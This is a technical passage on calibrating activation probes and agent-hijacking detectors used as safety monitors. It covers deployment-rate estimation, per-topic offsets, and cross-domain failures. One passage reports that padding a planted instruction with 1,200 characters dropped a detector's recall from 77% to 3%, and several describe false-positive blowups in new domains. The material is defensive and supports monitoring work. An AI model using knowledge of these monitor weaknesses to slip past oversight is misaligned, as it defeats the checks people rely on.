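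Labelling more of the high-scoring messages reduces the cost. The developer divides the traffic into groups by score, labels a random sample from each, and multiplies each group's share of positives by the group's share of the traffic. In the flag example, 29% of flagged messages are positive, compared with 0.2% of unflagged ones. Suppose the developer labels 200 of the 27,800 flagged messages in a million and finds 58 positives, then labels 600 of the 972,200 unflagged ones and finds one. The estimated number of positives is

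27,800 × 58/200 + 972,200 × 1/600 ≈ 8,060 + 1,620 = 9,680

or 0.97% of the traffic. Without the reweighting, the 59 positives among 800 labels would suggest a rate of 7.4%.

With the best split between the two groups, this design needs about a third as many labels as a simple random sample. The saving is limited because the developer must still estimate how many positives the probe missed. In the calculation above, the single unflagged positive represents 1,620 messages. Finding none would have lowered the estimate to 0.81%, and finding three would have raised it to 1.29%. Several score groups instead of two would help a little if the probe ranks messages well. The developer must sample every group, because positives in a group with no labels would never be counted.

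If the developer trusts the probe's measured recall, a much cheaper estimate is possible. The share of traffic that is both flagged and positive equals f times precision, and it also equals π_d times recall. Therefore

π_d = f · precision / TPR

and the developer needs to label only flagged messages to measure precision. The table compares the labels needed for a standard error of 20% of the deployment rate.

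| Messages labelled | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 2,475 | 24,975 |
| Flagged messages sampled more heavily | about 800 | about 8,100 |
| Flagged messages only, assuming 80% recall | about 60 | about 620 |

Unlike the Rogan-Gladen formula, the last method is unaffected by a change in the false-positive rate, because it uses the labels to measure how many flags are false. But it does depend on recall. If the probe catches only 40% of real positives, instead of the assumed 80%, the estimate will be half the true rate. Probes trained and tested on generated positives are at risk of this error. Even so, an estimate wrong by a factor of two is good enough for many decisions, and 60 labels are a reasonable first step.

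Labelling mistakes also matter more when positives are rare. Suppose reviewers catch every positive but wrongly mark 0.5% of negatives as positive. The audit would then give a rate of 1.5% when the true rate is 1%, and 0.6% when the true rate is 0.1%. Collecting more labels cannot fix this, but a second, more careful review of everything marked positive removes most of these false positives, and it takes little time because there are few such messages.

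An audit of real traffic can also make later estimates from unlabelled scores more accurate. If the audit shows a deployment rate of 1% while the probe flags 3.77% of messages, and recall is 80%, the false-positive rate in use must be 3%. The developer can then use this figure in the Rogan-Gladen formula. If the flagged share later rises to 4.54%, the new estimate of the deployment rate is 2%.

Lipton and colleagues use the same reasoning to detect changes in class frequencies. Under label shift, and with an invertible confusion matrix, the distribution of a classifier's predictions changes only if the class frequencies do. The developer can therefore use a statistical test to compare this week's predictions with those from the week of the audit, and repeat the audit if the test detects a difference. A change in the false-positive rate would also trigger the test, and the developer can only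 distinguish it from a change in class frequencies by collecting new labels.

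## When more than the class frequencies changes

The prior offset, the precision formula and the estimators of the deployment rate all rely on the assumption that the inputs within each class have the same distribution in training and in use. Changes in traffic can break this assumption, and so can the way a developer builds the balanced dataset.

### Selection that depends on the input

Discarding negatives at random requires only a constant offset, because every negative has the same chance of staying in the data. Suppose instead that the chance also depends on the activation x, and write a(1, x) and a(0, x) for the probabilities of keeping a positive and a negative. If f(x) is the true log-odds in the traffic, the log-odds in the retained data are

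f(x) + log[a(1, x) / a(0, x)]

The developer has to subtract the second term to recover f(x). If that term varies with x, the right correction differs between messages, so a single offset is wrong for most of them.

Filtering out ambiguous cases, as McKenzie's team did, has this effect. Suppose the filter removes 60% of the negatives that would score about 0.9, because many of them look risky, but only 10% of the positives with that score. The ratio a(1, x) / a(0, x) is then 0.9/0.4, so the odds from a probe calibrated on the filtered data are 2.25 times too high at that score. At a deployment rate of 1%, a score of 0.9 should become 0.039, but adjusting only for the class frequencies gives 0.083.

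If the dataset lacks some kind of hard negative, a(0, x) is zero for those examples and no finite offset exists. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports how five activation probes performed on such cases. The probes separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.996 on broad data, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on 70 matched pairs of a harmful and a harmless request. At their original thresholds, they flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless requests. Choosing new thresholds on labelled matched pairs still left an error of 23–33%, so most of the problem was how the probes ranked the requests, not where the thresholds were set.

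Minimal pairs cause the opposite problem, because hard negatives are far more common in them than in traffic. Generated positives do not come from traffic, so the formula does not apply to them. As with SMOTE's synthetic cases, labelled real positives are needed to measure how much the scores of generated positives differ from those of real ones.

### Balancing within topics

Developers often balance the classes within each topic so that a probe cannot succeed by detecting the topic. Suppose a developer trains a probe to detect requests for help making dangerous substances, using equal numbers of positives and negatives within the chemistry messages and within the cooking messages. In use, chemistry makes up 2% of the traffic, and 5% of chemistry messages are positive. Cooking makes up the other 98%, and 0.01% of cooking messages are positive.

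A million messages then contain 1,000 positives about chemistry and 98 about cooking, so the overall deployment rate is 0.11%. About 91% of positives in the traffic concern chemistry, compared with 1.9% of negatives. In the training data, chemistry is equally common in both classes. The mix of topics within each class therefore differs from training, so label shift doesn't hold for the traffic as a whole.

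It can still hold within each topic. The likelihood ratio within topic k is then the same in training and in use, so it cancels as it did for the single offset, leaving one offset per topic:

z_d = z_t + logit(π_d,k) − logit(π_t,k)

Here π_d,k and π_t,k are the deployment and training rates within topic k. The training rate is one half in both topics, so the last term is zero.

| Rate used for the offset | Share positive | Offset | Correct or corrected probability for a score of 0.99 |
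|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 5% | −2.94 | 0.84 |
| Cooking | 0.01% | −9.21 | 0.01 |
| All traffic | 0.11% | −6.81 | 0.10 |

With a single offset, both kinds of message get 0.10, which is far too low for chemistry and ten times too high for cooking. The difference between the two offsets is the evidence from the topic, which balancing removed. Chemistry is 48 times as common among positives as among negatives, and the log of 48 is 3.87, the difference between −6.81 and −2.94.

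An ordinary calibration curve may not show the error. If, within each class, the scores have the same distribution for both topics, about 11% of the messages that score 0.99 are about chemistry and the rest about cooking. Their average probability of being positive is 0.10, so the curve for all traffic lies on the diagonal. The developer has to draw a separate curve for each topic to see the error.

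The error matters for alarms too. Suppose the scores in each topic follow the example with normal scores, and the developer flags every message with a corrected probability above 0.5. On a million messages, the results are:

| Correction | Positives caught, of 1,098 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One offset for all traffic | 43 | 22 |
| One offset per topic | 460 | 144 |

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, using the probe with the single offset results in only 2% fewer errors than using no probe, while using it with the topic offsets results in 29% fewer.

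Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, prove that the correction formula for any number of classes also works within groups, using each group's own class frequencies. The proof requires that, for each combination of class and group, the remaining inputs have the same distribution in training and in use. For the probe, dangerous chemistry requests in the traffic must resemble those in training, and the same must be true of the other three combinations.

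The formula also starts from a probability that takes the topic into account, whereas a probe's only input is the activation. The two probabilities are the same if the topic can be determined from the activation. A second probe can then be used to detect the topic and select the offset. The first probe must also be calibrated within each topic on the balanced data, which the developer can check with held-out examples.

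When the topic is uncertain, correcting for only the likelier one can give a very wrong answer. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) describes a better method, which predicts the probability of every combination of class and topic, adjusts each for its new frequency, and then sums over the topics. Suppose a message scores 0.99 whichever topic it belongs to, and a topic classifier trained on equal amounts of both topics gives chemistry a 90% chance. Choosing chemistry gives a corrected probability of 0.84, but the better method gives 0.44 because cooking messages are 49 times as common in the traffic. If the activation gives no evidence about the topic, the method gives 0.10, the same as the single offset.

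Changes within groups can also go unnoticed when the overall deployment rate stays the same. In Teisseyre and Mielniczuk's example, half the population is over 40. The share with a disease rises from 40% to 50% in the older group and falls from 20% to 10% in the younger one. The overall share remains 30%, so estimating the overall rate would not reveal that the older group needs an offset of +0.41 and the younger group one of −0.81.

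Teisseyre and Mielniczuk estimate the rates within groups from unlabelled data, using a version of expectation-maximisation. This would be difficult for the cooking messages because, at a deployment rate of 0.01%, even a tiny error in the assumed false-positive rate would outweigh the true positives.

The developer could avoid topic offsets by balancing the classes overall, using random samples of real positives and real negatives. The probe would then learn that chemistry is evidence of danger, and one offset would work for all topics. But that association would no longer hold if, for example, a new group of customers sent thousands of harmless chemistry questions. A probe trained on data balanced within topics needs only new offsets when the rates within topics change.

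### How large other shifts can be

Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors of hijacked agents on a kind of work that was not in the training data. The agent sessions came from five domains (email, banking, web, coding and medical), each with its own tools. They trained the detectors on four domains and tested them on the fifth, keeping the thresholds from training.

One detector turns each step of a session into an embedding with a frozen sentence encoder, then scores the sequence with a small transformer. In three domains, harmless sessions scored much higher than the negatives in training:

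| New domain | Rise in negatives' average logit | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 5.2 | 4.6% |
| Coding | 5.8 | 4.9% |
| Web | 7.4 | 10.6% |

With all five domains in training, the false-positive rate was 0.1%. Going from 50% to 1% positives requires a logit offset of 4.6. The logits rose by more than this, but the rises probably overstate the evidence, because the detector separated the original classes almost perfectly, which often makes logits too extreme. The false-positive rates are easier to interpret. If the detector still caught 80% of attacks, precision at a 2% attack rate would fall from 94% to 13% in the web domain.

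In the other two domains, the detector's main problem was missed attacks. Its recall fell to 34.5% in banking and 62.0% in email, compared with 79.6% when it was trained on all the domains. A developer therefore can't prepare for a new domain by always raising the threshold.

The logistic regression on tools and behaviour failed in all five new domains. Its false-positive rate rose from 12–32%, depending on the domain, to 50–72%. Its inputs include how often the agent calls each known tool, and in a new domain these counts are all zero. After standardisation, the zeros add 1.7 to 1.9 to the logit of every session, whether harmless or attacked.

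A recurrent network had a similar weakness, because its training data never included the token that stands for an unknown tool. Hiding every tool name in the original test set raised the network's false-positive rate from 4.5% to 73.7%. Replacing a fifth of the tool names with the unknown token during training kept the rate between 5% and 7%, without making the network worse on known tools. Activation probes don't have missing inputs of this kind, so the embedding-based detector is a closer comparison. It failed even though its input included the new tools' names.

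Resetting the thresholds without labels only partly helped. The team used 200 unlabelled sessions from the new domain to choose a threshold that flagged the same share of sessions as before. This lowered the logistic regression's average false-positive rate to 22–31%. But at a 2% attack rate, the recurrent network caught only 12–27% of attacks. Its AUROC in the new domains had fallen to 0.64–0.74, and changing the threshold does not change how the network ranks sessions.

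Attackers can also change the inputs. Adding 1,200 characters to the text that carries the planted instruction reduced the logistic regression's recall from 77% to 3%, because the model had learned to associate short tool outputs with attacks. The test measured only the scores, not whether the longer attacks would still work on an agent.

These detectors do not read activations, and the sessions are synthetic, with no tools shared between domains, so the shifts may be larger than in typical monitoring. Evidence suggests that probe thresholds also transfer badly. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, 2026) built difference-of-means probes to detect violations of written rules. A direction fitted on ten datasets ranked cases from an eleventh with an average AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.849 for a direction fitted and tested on the same dataset.

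Sadhu and colleagues also report that a fixed threshold meant to catch 95% of violations raised the false-positive rate to 77–94% when used across domains. Poor ranking may explain some of these false positives. If the scores in each class were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.728 would mean a false-positive rate of about 78% at 95% recall, even with the best possible threshold.

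Other shifts are milder. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), 10% of text positions in ordinary text exceeded a threshold, compared with 3.8% in number-heavy answers and 12.7% in chat instructions. These shares cover all text positions, so they are not false-positive rates, but they show that a new type of text does not always change a probe's scores drastically. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-positive rate on different harmless traffic. Gao's 10% limit lacked this ability on AgentDojo, where it produced nearly twice as many false alarms as intended.

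### Underestimation on balanced test sets

The calibration curves of McKenzie and colleagues mostly showed underestimation even on balanced test sets, so class frequencies can't explain it. A likely cause is that the probes were trained on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested on mostly real ones. In difficult prompts that the team wrote by hand, adding humour or surrounding a harmful request with ordinary content sometimes lowered the scores of high-stakes messages. One prompt asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions for harassing people on the street. If real high-stakes messages contain more ordinary content than generated ones, they will tend to score lower.

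The prior offset would not repair this error. Suppose 45% of the messages with a score of 0.3 are positive on balanced data. If the positive rate in deployment is 1%, their correct probability is 0.008, but the offset alone gives 0.004. The change in inputs makes the probe's scores too low, but the change in class frequencies makes the uncorrected score of 0.3 far too high overall, so a developer who saw only the overestimation in deployment might miss the effect of the changed inputs.

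In a post on the forum LessWrong about the study, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues say that the underestimation would need correcting before the probes were used for user-facing decisions. They consider it less of a problem for filtering.

The error can also go the other way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on 16 frozen image encoders to classify satellite images, then added simulated clouds, sensor noise and motion blur. On clean images, the average expected calibration error was below 0.04. With moderate cloud, it was above 0.2 for all but one encoder, and almost all the probes were overconfident. Temperature scaling fitted on 400 clean images did not prevent this. Recalibration has to use data that resemble the deployment data, because neither the size nor the direction of the error can be predicted from the original test set.

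### Telling the causes apart

The cause can't be identified from unlabelled traffic alone. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that predicting labels or their frequencies in new data isn't feasible without some assumption about what has changed.

The most direct test is to compare each class's scores in the traffic with its scores in the held-out data. Under label shift, the two distributions should match. For the negatives, a random sample of traffic is enough when positives are rare. In the example with normal scores, the difference in average logit between 10,000 traffic messages and 1,000 held-out negatives has a standard error of 0.08. If 1% of the traffic is positive, the positives raise the traffic average by only 0.05, so a shift of several logits in the negatives would be obvious.

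Checking the positives requires labels, and the developer should sample messages from every score range and reweight, as in an audit of the deployment rate. Looking for positives only among high-scoring messages could hide a large fall in the positives' scores. In the example, positives have an average logit of 2.7, but those with scores above 0.99 have an average logit of 5.9.

The next step is to fit two regressions on labelled messages from the traffic. The first keeps the slope at 1 and estimates only a constant a:

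logit P(y=1) = z + prior offset + a

Under label shift, a should be close to zero if the probe was calibrated at the training rate and the assumed deployment rate is right. The second regression replaces z with s·z, so it also estimates the calibration slope s. The table shows the estimates the second regression would give in the example with normal scores, given enough data.

| What has changed | Slope s | Constant a |
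|---|---|---|
| Only the class frequencies | 1 | 0 |
| All scores are 2 higher | 1 | −2 |
| Only negatives' scores are 2 higher | 0.63 | −0.63 |
| Only positives' scores are 2 lower | 0.63 | +0.63 |

A constant of −2 with a slope of 1 could also mean that the assumed deployment rate is 7.4 times too high. The corrected probabilities are the same either way. The distinction matters for alarms because the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold has risen only if the scores have moved. Comparing the negatives' scores shows whether they have.

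To decide whether the second regression is necessary, the developer can compare how well the two fit. If estimating the slope raises the log-likelihood by more than 1.92, the slope differs from 1 at the 5% significance level. A developer who already knew that the slope was wrong at the training rate should apply the earlier recalibration before running these tests, so that the existing error isn't mistaken for a shift in the data.

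A slope near zero means the score no longer helps distinguish the classes. When Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on their synthetic sessions and tested them on AgentDojo, every AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52. The logistic regression flagged 22.4% of harmless sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones. Recalibrating it would give every session roughly the same probability, which would be calibrated but wouldn't help decide which sessions to flag.

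### Recalibrating on real traffic

If the developer fits Platt scaling to a labeled random sample of the traffic, the fit already includes the prior offset and any other change that a new constant and slope can describe.

The number of positives limits how accurate the fit can be. The next table is for normally distributed scores, as before, and a deployment rate of 1%. The constant column gives the factor by which the odds could be too high or too low, at 95% confidence, when the slope is fixed. The slope column gives the 95% margin of error on the slope when the developer estimates both the constant and the slope.

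| Positives in the sample | Messages to label | Error in the odds, constant only | Error in the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.1 times | ±0.37 |
| 25 | 2,500 | 1.6 times | ±0.24 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 1.4 times | ±0.17 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.3 times | ±0.12 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 1.2 times | ±0.08 |

About 25 positives are enough to fit a useful new constant, but fitting a new slope takes 50 to 100. With 10 positives, a developer could barely distinguish a slope of 0.63 from 1. Collecting the same number of positives takes ten times as many labels at a deployment rate of 0.1% as at 1%.

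Labelling more of the messages near the decision boundary saves a lot of work, because a message with probability p contributes p(1 − p) to the information about the constant. This is at least 0.16 if p is between 0.2 and 0.8, compared with an average of 0.007 for a random message. The regression needs no weights as long as the relationship in logits is a straight line, but the developer should still label some low-scoring messages in case it isn't.

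Estimating a separate offset for each topic requires labeled messages from that topic. Finding 25 positives takes about 500 random chemistry messages but about 250,000 random cooking messages. For cooking, an upper limit on the rate of positives may be enough. If 3,000 random cooking messages contain no positives, the rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. A score of 0.99 then corresponds to a probability of at most 0.09, which is low enough to rule out an alarm for many purposes.

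When the probe's ranking has become worse, new labels may be more useful for training than for recalibration. McKenzie and colleagues report that training on 32 labelled examples from the target data raised their probes' average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 raised it above 0.97. They drew equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples, so the 32 included 16 positives. At a deployment rate of 1%, finding 16 positives by random sampling would take about 1,600 labels.

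The retrained probe still needs recalibration and the prior offset, so the developer should keep some of the real positives out of training.
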